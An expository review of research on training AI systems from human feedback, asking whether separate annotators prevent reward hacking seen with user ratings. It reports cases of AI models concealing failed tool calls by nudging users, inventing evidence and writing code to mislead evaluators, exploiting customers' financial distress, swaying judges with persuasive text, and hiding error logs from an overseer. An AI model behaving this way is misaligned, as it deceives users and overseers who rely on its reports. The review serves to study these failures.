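- It judged the assistant against a long list of written principles, which they call a constitution.
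- It scored harm from 1 to 5, and they removed any conversation that scored above 2.
- It had the short instruction again, but the conversations it flagged became thumbs-down examples.

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no variant was clearly the best. When Williams and colleagues combined the five-point score with the thumbs-down examples, the benefits were not additive.

In the booking environment, the filter stopped the policy from falsely confirming bookings, but the policy began to steer users away from booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The user then had less reason to ask about the ticket, so the policy could avoid disclosing that the tool had failed. A user would probably discover a false confirmation eventually, but might never discover why the assistant had brought up the weather.

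Williams and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, reading the conversations as a third party, struggled to recognise subtle nudging in both booking-assistance and action-advice. In booking-assistance it could see the failed tool call, and its instructions explained that the user could not see it and that hiding an error was a form of deception. But asking about the weather is ordinary good service unless the assistant asks because the booking failed. To tell which it was, it would help to know whether the assistant also raises the weather when a booking succeeds. GPT-4o-mini could not make that comparison, because it judged one conversation at a time and no booking in this environment ever succeeded.

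Therapy-talk and political-questions went wrong for a different reason. The reader recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the policy still learned to produce harmful replies from the borderline cases that remained. This is probably because the simulated users' ratings still ranked those cases. If users consistently rate a mildly encouraging reply above a neutral one, training pushes the policy towards more encouragement, and this can continue past the point where the reader would object.

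The experiment is therefore a weaker test of third-party annotation than it first appears. The outside reader decided which conversations to exclude, but users' ratings still determined which of the remaining ones counted as good. Even in the variant with thumbs-down examples, all the positive examples came from users. An annotator who supplied the whole reward would have favoured encouragement in the borderline therapy cases only if he liked it himself. But he could have missed the nudge in the booking environment, as GPT-4o-mini did.

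### What anonymity protects

Williams and colleagues expect policies to game paid annotators and model judges too, since both see only part of the situation and make mistakes. They cite a user study by Wen and colleagues in which training led models to mislead outside evaluators. But they argue that annotators have one important advantage, which is that the policy generally has no information about the annotator who will evaluate it. It therefore cannot exploit that person's quirks and has to rely on whatever works on average.

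For annotators, $p$ in the inequality above is the share of the pool that a harmful reply would win over, and nothing the user types can raise it. If 2 percent of contractors approve of anyone who quits a job, telling the bookkeeper to resign increases the expected reward only if their extra enthusiasm outweighs the disapproval of the other 98 percent. The policy can't give that advice only to the annotators who would like it.

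Anonymity does not protect against a harmful reply that most annotators don't mind. If $b$ is close to zero, the reply can be rewarded overall even if only a small share of annotators like it, because the others barely penalize it. Flattery could spread this way, with a few annotators rewarding it and the rest barely noticing.

Williams and colleagues make an exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did. Like ordinary users, these paid annotators reveal things about themselves as they type. A worker who mentions her faith or gets impatient with caveats gives the policy a cue about the person who will choose between its next two replies.

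### Small pools, single judges and shared rulebooks

The argument assumes that annotators are numerous, randomly assigned and different from one another. Real annotators may not be.

InstructGPT had about 40 contractors. If one of them had done a tenth of the work, his tastes would have shaped a tenth of the data, but the policy would still have had no way to tell which replies he would see. Assigning work by topic makes this easier to predict. If one former accountant rates every conversation about tax, the word "tax" signals who the rater will be, and the policy can learn to match his preferences in those conversations without representing him as an individual. The favourite-colour experiment suggests that a cue this arbitrary would be enough for the policy to learn this. Random assignment would break the link between topic and rater, but the developer would lose the benefit of having an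 accountant check the tax advice.

When a single model is the judge, the average over the pool is that judge's rating. The same judge, with the same weaknesses, scores every reply in training, so the policy has nothing to learn about who is rating, and anonymity provides almost no protection. The booking filter was a single judge, and its blind spot for nudging was there in every conversation. Using several judges helps only if they have different blind spots. A single judge has one advantage over gameable users, because the policy has less reason to confine an exploit to a few vulnerable people. If it uses the same exploit on everyone, ordinary testing is more likely to reveal it.

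Hundreds of annotators who share a culture can rate like a single judge. If nearly all of them admire decisiveness, a reply that tells a bookkeeper to stop dithering will score well with almost any of them.

A rulebook is meant to make annotators agree, and much of that agreement is useful. For example, an instruction to check whether the assistant asked about money would limit how much a contractor's dislike of managers affects the ratings. However, everyone who follows the rulebook is unlikely to penalize a problem that it omits. Including a problem in the rulebook may not be enough either. The constitution that GPT-4o-mini applied explicitly prohibited misleading language and manipulative activities, but it did not clearly outperform the short instruction.

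The anonymity argument holds for individual annotators' quirks but not for weaknesses they share. Even a large pool of anonymous annotators can make the same mistakes, so a developer would have to measure how much their mistakes overlap to know how much protection the pool provides.

### Real users and stored memory

All of Williams and colleagues' training results come from simulated users and small models from 2024, in conversations of one or two turns. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than the short conversations. They expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. Later work with real users supports parts of their account.

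At Meta, training on hearts produced a gaming strategy that worked on average. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. In the live test, the share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72 percent in the baseline model to 2.8 percent in the model with the largest weight on hearts. That model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still typing. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where emotionally dependent users might be more common. This is not evidence of targeting, because Han and colleagues broke their results down by type of conversation and did not compare how the model treated different kinds of people within a type.

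Reward models fitted to real users' reactions appear to pick up cues about the rater. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in public use, reports that such models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. They also learned to recognise the type of conversation, since the ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. The team judged these reward models unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This shows that information about the rater can enter the reward, but not that a policy would exploit it, because a bonus for the user's existing good mood goes equally to every reply to the same message.

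Stored memory gives the policy cues about the user from before the conversation began. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 changed memory and also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that user feedback probably amplified the model's sycophancy. It also reports that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Because the changes were released together, the episode does not show how much each contributed.

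Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, isolated the effect of context on models that were already trained. They had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each, and then asked several models for personal advice with and without that history. A language model checked whether each answer found any fault with the user. When the models had a memory profile distilled from the history, overly agreeable answers increased by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini, with no significant change for GPT 5.1. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and also concluded that such systems may increase sycophancy.

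Not all of this effect comes from knowing the user. Jain and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout became 15 percent more agreeable even after synthetic conversations that had nothing to do with the person asking. Their test of political explanations is closer to the mechanism that Williams and colleagues proposed. Participants rated how far each explanation reflected their own views, and context raised these ratings only when the model could infer those views accurately. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred the views of 71 percent of participants at least roughly accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45 percent. Jain and colleagues did not train any model on these participants' ratings, so their results show that current models fit answers to the user, but not how much of this comes from user feedback.

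Even when a third party does the rating, all these cues remain in the policy's input, where they can serve other aims. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant, with a hidden instruction to push the option they would not have recommended on their own. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but with it, the assistant cited her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

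Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or financial strain in this way. Across the nine open models, an openly stated sales goal increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more when customers said money was tight than when they said it was not an issue. The difference between anxious and calm customers was 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little were slightly less exposed than those who claimed some knowledge, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1 percent of its replies.

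The models in this study used cues about the customer because they were instructed to, not because ratings had taught them to. But if a rulebook told annotators to reward assistants that close a sale, training could teach a policy to use the same cues, however little it knew about the annotators. Keeping the annotators anonymous would stop the policy from exploiting their quirks, but it wouldn't protect the customer's vulnerabilities.

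Annotators would also have to notice when a reply is exploitative. Jiang and colleagues found that models acting as judges without special training averaged at most 62 percent accuracy at this, on a test set where chance was 50 percent. Detectors trained for the task reached 79 percent, but they did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. Telling whether a push came from the company's instruction or from the model's own preference was harder still. When the instruction told the assistant to hide its goal, detectors trained only on openly stated goals scored 53 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Adding examples of several instruction styles to the training data raised the score to 84.

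## Transcript persuasion: what a separate annotator does not remove

An annotator who gives the policy no cues about himself can still misjudge a conversation because of its wording. For example, the assistant told the bookkeeper that six years is long enough to know what she wants. A contractor annotating the log may find that line wise and rate the advice higher than if it had been worded more plainly.

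Transcript persuasion is a change in a reader's judgement that the text causes apart from its actual quality. Take two transcripts $\tau$ and $\tau'$ of equal quality and give them to an annotator who is in the same state $\phi$ each time. Leaving random noise aside, he has been subject to transcript persuasion if

$$g(\tau',\phi) \neq g(\tau,\phi)$$

Transcript persuasion excludes cases where an annotator changes his mind because the assistant gave a sound reason, since the reason is part of the reply's quality.

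A persistent change in state affects the reward only if another rating follows it. Transcript persuasion needs only one reading and one rating, which is why an annotator persuaded by the conspiracy content rated it as highly as Bob did after he came to believe it.

Annotators also make honest errors that don't depend on a reply's wording. A tired contractor may press the wrong button, but he is as likely to do this on a good reply as on a bad one, so a policy gains nothing from it. When the text itself causes the mistake, a policy can learn to write more of that text. If replies with a confident claim that annotators cannot check score slightly better, training will make such claims more common. Ordinary ignorance can turn into transcript persuasion in the same way. If most contractors wrongly believe that notice periods are always two weeks, replies that agree with them will score well.

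Researchers can measure any of this only with a standard of quality that doesn't depend on the reader. Reading tests and programming problems have one, unlike the bookkeeper's question. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem in hard legal questions, where nobody can count a model judge's mistakes because there is no agreed answer. The paper therefore examines whether legal content or rhetorical form has more effect on the decision, and compares the models' assessments of argument strength with those of human experts.

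### Readers with three minutes, or ten

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing to outside readers.

In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. It then argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people had already settled the right answers, without a time limit. In APPS, a programming benchmark, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average).

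Wen and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, one for each task, to imitate good answers, then applied reinforcement learning. For the reading task they did this twice, with different reward models. They trained the task-specific one to imitate people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. They trained the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users enter prompts and compare two models' replies, so its data came from participant raters.

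Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to fit a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

The evaluators had not taken part in producing the answers. For the reading task there were 35, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per answer with the passage in front of them. For programming there were 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on test cases of their own. All had passed a trial phase, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.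 Wen and colleagues compared the two models on four measures:

- Correctness is the share of answers that are right by the benchmark's standard.
- Approval is the share that evaluators thought were right, with more than 50 percent confidence.
- The error rate is the share of evaluators' verdicts that were wrong.
- The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

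| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Barely changed | Barely changed | Barely changed |
| Approval | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |
| Error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed coins.

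Their written explanations help show why. Both reading models invented evidence, but the earlier model's was often irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model produced plausible statistics and quotations. The earlier model also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which the trained model usually didn't do. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. One evaluator wrote four tests, saw the program pass them all, and marked it as certainly correct, although it passed 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests.

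Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused most of the effect.

### Would more time, tools or readers have helped?

Three minutes is very little time to check an answer against a passage of 5,000 tokens (well over 3,000 words). The people who set the right answers had no time limit, so a careful reader could have avoided these errors. But they also had not read the model's argument, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two advantages. An annotator could have both by working out an answer, with no time limit, before reading the model's. In the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and still made more mistakes, but this shows only that 18 extra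 seconds were not enough.

The programming evaluators could run the code but still missed faults, because training had rewarded programs for passing the kind of simple tests that evaluators wrote. The benchmark's full test suite caught these faults. A checking tool is therefore most useful when it runs checks that the policy has not already learned to get past during training.

Adding readers helps less than one might expect, because the trained models misled most of them. The error rate rose for 71 percent of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76 percent with the general reward and 90 percent in programming. Suppose that each reader independently approves a wrong answer with probability $p$. The probability that a majority of three approves it is

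$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

With the general reward, $p$ was 0.467 before training, so a majority of three readers would have approved 45 percent of wrong answers. After training, $p$ was 0.702 and the majority would have approved 79 percent, more than a single reader would. Requiring all three readers to approve would cut this to 35 percent, but it would also reject more correct answers. These figures are only illustrative because real answers differ in how misleading they are.

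The experiment shows that outside readers can judge a model's text less accurately after training has optimised that text. It does not compare them with people taking part in a conversation, and it includes no conversations. Nobody asked the question for their own reasons, replied to the model or acted on its answer.

### A reward model that never saw the story

The cause of the effect is also in serious dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage and scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. The policy received the passage during training, but cut to about a tenth of its length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, about 86 to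 88 percent did not contain enough information to settle the question.

A policy in that position cannot learn to answer correctly, and a reward model without the passage could not have rewarded it for doing so, but the policy could still learn to sound correct. In Chandna and colleagues' runs of the original code, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

They then gave the policy and the general reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward rose. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up.

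According to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help in checking an argument, and that the paper did not mention the restriction. They also found that about 30 percent of the programming problems had been cut short and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not rerun the programming task, the task-specific reward or the human evaluations. Their corrected model still got 28 percent of its answers wrong, and nobody knows how convincing readers would have found those answers.

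The finding about readers holds despite this criticism, because the evaluators had the passage in front of them and still approved 70 percent of the wrong answers from the model trained with the general reward. But the experiment is poor evidence that a well-run training process would produce such answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback, but they doubt the experiment shows much about how often training on annotators' feedback has the same result.

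Leaving the passage out of a reading test is a mistake, but conversation logs often lack the facts needed to judge personal advice. A contractor can't check the bookkeeper's savings, just as the reward model couldn't check the story. Without those facts, an annotator who doesn't penalise unsupported advice has little to reward except how sensible it sounds.

### Assertive wording and length

A more direct test of what sways annotators is to change one feature of a text and compare the ratings. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions, some asking for an authoritative tone and others for a cautious one. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality, marked specific errors, and judged how assertive and complex each text was. Because the instructions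 might also change how many errors a text actually contained, the researchers labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without any instruction about tone, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious texts had more.

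Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive. Complex language also correlated with higher ratings (0.53), but preferring it was not obviously a mistake, because the researchers found fewer factual errors in complex texts.

The crowdworkers' overall impression also seems to have affected how they judged particular errors. When Hosking and colleagues showed them a reply to a different request, the crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant but also marked it as less factual, although being off topic did not make its claims less true. In the overall ratings, a factual error lowered a reply's rating much less than a refusal to answer did.

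If annotators reward assertiveness, training on their ratings should make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that it does. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

Hosking and colleagues recommend trained and well-paid annotators. When they labelled the outputs themselves, they caught errors that the crowdworkers missed, but they had designed the experiment and acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were trained, selected and paid for accuracy, and still approved many wrong answers. Training probably helps most when it gives annotators a specific way to check a claim, such as looking up the length of a notice period.

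Length can also make an answer look better than it is. Kabir and colleagues, cited by Hosking and colleagues, found that people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39 percent of the time, although 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. They attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. Wen and colleagues cite a case in which training on a reward model fitted to upvotes from a question-and-answer site produced longer, lower-quality replies.

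### Flattery and model judges

Flattery should have less effect on a separate annotator than on the user, because the assistant directs it at the user. If the assistant tells the bookkeeper that she is obviously the most capable person in her firm, she may enjoy the compliment, but it isn't about the contractor rating the log. A policy could learn to write sentences that please the annotator, but they would look odd in a chat with the user.

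In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested flattery and other persuasion techniques on language models acting as judges. They added persuasive sentences to wrong solutions to maths problems without changing the maths, so the quality of the solutions stayed the same, as the definition of transcript persuasion requires. All 14 judge models were susceptible, with average scores rising by up to 8 percent. Flattery usually worked, but it was one of the weaker techniques and raised scores by only about 1 percent when it did.

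Larger models were not much more resistant to the persuasion. The effect also appeared when a judge compared two solutions, and instructions meant to counter it removed only part of it. The newest judge in the study was GPT-4.1 mini, from 2025, so the size of the effect may differ for current models.

The judges also scored these wrong solutions far too high before any persuasion. On a scale from 0 to 5, Qwen 2.5 72B, a large open model, gave them about 3.5 on five of the six problem sets. Some of that score may be fair credit for sound steps, but much of it is probably error unrelated to persuasion, and that error is many times larger than the effect of persuasion.

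In training, though, the smaller effect could matter more, because raising every reply's rating by the same amount gives none of them an advantage. A small bonus that reliably goes to replies with a certain kind of sentence pushes the policy toward writing that kind of sentence every time. Filtering conversations with a second model does not avoid this, because that model also has to read the text.

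### Is reading less persuasive than taking part?

The case for a separate annotator would be stronger if reading a conversation were much less persuasive than taking part in it. The closest evidence comes from experiments that compare a conversation with a static message.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how far people in the UK changed their opinions on political issues after either talking to a model that was trying to persuade them or reading a 200-word message it had written. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52 percent more with GPT-4.5, so reading had about 71 and 66 percent of the effect of talking.

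Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, found that people changed their answers about as often after talking with a chatbot as after reading a short text. Participants answered five policy questions in Hebrew, then either discussed them with a chatbot on Telegram or read a paragraph on each. They changed 19.2 percent of their answers after the discussion and 18.4 percent after reading. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of the size that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

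*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports a third comparison, among people in the US who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it. Some then discussed it with GPT-5.2, while others received a single message the model wrote in response to their reasons. Both reduced belief, and Costello and colleagues conclude that the effect did not depend on a dialogue.

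None of these experiments had people read a conversation between the AI and someone else, so the static messages they used are only a stand-in for transcripts. The messages addressed readers who were forming their own opinions, while a contractor reads what the assistant told another person in order to judge the assistant. Being a third party may make the contractor more critical, but it may also make him less guarded, since nobody seems to be trying to persuade him.

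A transcript also contains more text than a 200-word message. Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 percentage points per claim. Part of conversation's advantage may therefore come from the amount of information rather than from taking part. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The AI systems in that study normally wrote 294 words per reply and were 4.1 points more persuasive than elite debaters who had been coached on how the AI had beaten them. When the researchers limited the AI to about 50 words per reply and made it wait as long as a human would, its advantage disappeared, although the conversations had about as many turns as before.

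The limit changed both length and speed, so it is unclear which mattered more. But a contractor reading a log gets the full text without waiting. If the amount of text is what persuades people, the experiments with short messages underestimate how persuasive a transcript can be.

In the 2025 experiments, giving models information about the person they were talking to added only 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average. This suggests that a transcript may lose little of its persuasive effect on an annotator just because the assistant used information about the user to tailor its arguments. But all the models could still respond to what people wrote during the chat, so the experiments do not show how much less an argument persuades an annotator when the user's objections shaped it.

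A transcript includes the user's reactions, which a static message lacks. A user's thanks are good evidence that the reply pleased her but weak evidence that it was sound, and a hurried annotator may assume that a reply that pleased the user was also sound.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. One person would talk to the assistant, a second would read the log, and a third would read only the assistant's arguments, collected into one text. All three would give their opinion on the topic before and after, then rate the assistant. Comparing the first two people would measure the effect of taking part, and comparing the second and third would measure how much the user's replies sway a reader.

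### Facts, false claims and warnings

An annotator who is persuaded by good evidence in a transcript is doing the job properly. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade people without using facts or arguments, and this was the only change that made it substantially less persuasive. People seem to have given up conspiracy theories mainly because they received good evidence against them.

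False evidence can look the same as true evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from their 2025 conversations and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An annotator who is impressed by the number of facts in a reply, and does not check them, may reward a policy for inventing some. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers, whose counts of the claims in a conversation correlated closely (0.87). A developer could use similar tools to check factual claims on a large scale, but they would be little help with the assistant's remark that people seldom regret leaving a job that makes them miserable, unless someone had studied the question.

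A developer could also warn annotators that the text may be persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning before a conversation gave people some protection. But in Costello and colleagues' experiment, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not remove its effect. The two results are compatible, because a warning should not stop people from accepting good evidence. A developer would need to test whether a warning lowers annotators' ratings of persuasive but bad replies without lowering their ratings of good ones.

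## Private experience: what the transcript does not show

Private experience is what the user felt, knew, wanted or later found out that the transcript does not show. A warning may make the contractor read the bookkeeper's log more critically, but he still won't know how much money she has. Private experience overlaps with her rater state, but it also includes facts such as her savings, which are not a state of mind, and it excludes any mood she describes in the chat.

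Private experience has five parts. For each one, two users can leave identical transcripts and rightly give different ratings.

- What the user wanted: two people write that they haven't slept since their mother went into hospital. Both get a kind reply and answer "thank you". One wanted sympathy, and the other wanted to know how to get to sleep.
- What the user already knew: two people ask how to cut a heating bill, and the assistant suggests sealing draughts and turning down the boiler. One of them did both last winter and learns nothing.
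- What the user felt: two job applicants ask for blunt criticism of a cover letter, get it, and reply that they will fix it. One is grateful, and the other is so humiliated that she never applies.
- How the interaction went apart from its words: two travellers have the same chat about a cancelled train. One gets every reply at once, and the other waits 40 seconds for each on a cold platform.
- What happened afterwards: two people follow the same instructions for a leaking tap. One tap stops dripping, and the other floods the kitchen that night.

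If a tenth of the people who follow the instructions flood their kitchens, the instructions are probably at fault, but no transcript would show this. A single flood may just be bad luck.

Delay, effort and voice are private mainly because logs tend to leave them out, though users do notice them. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, had 179 people chat with customer-service agents that they believed were chatbots but that students were secretly operating. Of these, 47 strongly suspected or knew that a human was replying, and when asked why, they often mentioned slow or uneven replies. A developer could add the time of each message to the log or keep the recording of a spoken chat, but there is no similarly simple way to capture what a user wanted and didn't say.

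### An estimate that fits nobody

Suppose a user's satisfaction $u$ depends on the transcript $\tau$ and on her private experience $h$. A reader who has only $\tau$ can do no better than estimate the average over every $h$ that might lie behind it:

$$\hat{u}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(\tau,h) \mid \tau\,]$$

This estimate has the smallest average squared error of any that a reader could make from the text alone.

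Suppose 60 percent of users who write about their mother in hospital want comfort and rate the kind reply 5, while the other 40 percent want a solution and rate it 1. If an annotator cannot tell the two groups apart from the transcript, their best estimate is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 3.4$, which is 1.6 points too low for the first group and 2.4 points too high for the second. Hiring more annotators would not reduce these errors, because they would all read the same text.

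A participant knows which group she belongs to, but her rating can't be used to identify the next user's group if that user's message reads the same. Training a policy on participant ratings therefore also means optimizing for the best average. Participant ratings do reflect the real proportions of the groups, which an annotator has to guess. The table adds two replies to the example, one with only practical steps and one with both sympathy and practical steps.

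| Reply | Rating if user wanted comfort | Rating if user wanted a solution | True average (60/40) | Average if annotator assumes 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Practical | 2 | 5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

An annotator who assumes that half the users want comfort and half want practical help picks the wrong reply when choosing between the comforting one and the practical one. He still identifies the best reply correctly, because it suits both groups.

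Participants' ratings have their own problem when they are comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects feedback but is missing from the data used to fit the reward model. The paper proves that standard preference learning combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count, which in effect gives a reply a point each time a user ranks it above another. If users always choose the reply they would rate higher, the comforting reply averages 1.2 points, the combined one 1.0 and the practical one 0.8. The comforting reply wins although the combined one has the highest average rating, because the comparisons do not record that 40 percent of users found the comforting reply nearly useless. A contractor who considered both groups before comparing the replies would choose the combined one.

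### What training on a partial view rewards

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training a policy on feedback from an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. The evaluator forms a belief about the hidden part and rates each outcome by its expected value under that belief, much like the reader who settles on 3.4. Training then favours whatever looks best to the evaluator on average.

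In one example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the graphics card. The evaluator sees only the log. The agent earns 1 point for the driver and another 10 for a working CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. It can also suppress error messages, which keeps a failure out of the log. Because the evaluator dislikes this, the agent loses 6 points for a hidden failure.

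A log that mentions only the driver is therefore ambiguous. The agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. An honest error message would bring the total to −4, so hiding the failure raises the evaluator's estimate by 2 points.

The table gives the average result of each action, and how it looks to the evaluator, for two of the cases that Lang and colleagues tested. In one, CUDA installs successfully 50 percent of the time, and the evaluator estimates a 50 percent chance of a hidden failure when the log shows nothing. In the other, the installation works 10 percent of the time, and the evaluator puts that chance at 90 percent.

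| After installing the driver, the agent | Even odds, 50% suspicion: true value | How it looks | Long odds, 90% suspicion: true value | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With even odds, the agent should install CUDA and report any errors, but training teaches it to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if, compared with a reference policy, it looks better to the evaluator and increases her average overestimate of the result. Here that average rises from 0 to 1.5 points. The incentive would disappear only if the evaluator believed that a silent log had more than a five-in-six chance of concealing a failure.

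When the next installation is unlikely to succeed, however, the agent should stop after installing the driver, but a very suspicious evaluator would take the silent log for a hidden failure. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to this evaluator than a silent log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The evaluator underestimates this policy by less, but the true result is worse.

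They also consider the case where what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If one policy is truly best but doesn't look best, and another looks best but isn't truly best, they prove that the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the first.

A developer who knows exactly what the evaluator believes can still end up with an agent that hides errors. When Lang and colleagues built the correct beliefs into the reward learning, the agent learned the best policy in three of four test cases, one of which they attributed to luck. In the fourth, which had even odds, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the developer can infer only the average value of the two from the evaluator's choices.

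The examples are deliberately tiny, and the simulated evaluator calculates expected values, which real people do not do. The model also excludes transcript persuasion, meaning any direct influence of the agent's words on the evaluator. It is useful because it shows that a partial view is enough for an evaluator to reward concealment, even when she reasons consistently and nobody persuades her.

The bookkeeper's case differs in that the assistant knew no more about her savings than the contractor did, whereas the installing agent could see its own failure. But the assistant decided whether to ask. If the contractor tends to assume that people who are thinking of resigning can afford to, the advice looks fine to him when the assistant doesn't ask about savings, but reckless when it asks and she answers "two months". If a policy always encourages people to resign, training on his ratings could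 then teach it not to ask. If he instead assumes the worst whenever the assistant hasn't asked, the policy may learn a form of overjustification, in which it questions every user about rent, debts and dependants before it answers, including those who only wanted to complain about their manager.

### How well outsiders read feelings

Annotators' partial view would matter less if they could infer a user's private experience from the text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this for emotions in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*. In their study, 123 social media users in the United States supplied 729 of their own recent posts and marked which of 27 emotions each expressed, or marked it "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 also labelled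 the posts.

For individual emotions, agreement with the authors ranged from 0 (chance level) to 0.45. The table gives the averages across emotions, taking each group's majority vote as its answer.

| Who labelled the posts | Share of their labels that matched the author's | Share of the author's labels they found | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 38% | 29% | 0.32 |
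| People unlike the author | 36% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Language models | 38% | 50% | 0.40 |

The models detected more of the authors' emotions than human readers did, but their labels were correct no more often than those of readers who resembled the author. Giving the models the author's age, gender and race barely helped.

Readers did well when authors expressed the feeling in words such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly with posts like "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which the author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Some posts were replies from Reddit discussions that the readers couldn't see. Others sounded emotional, but their authors had marked them neutral.

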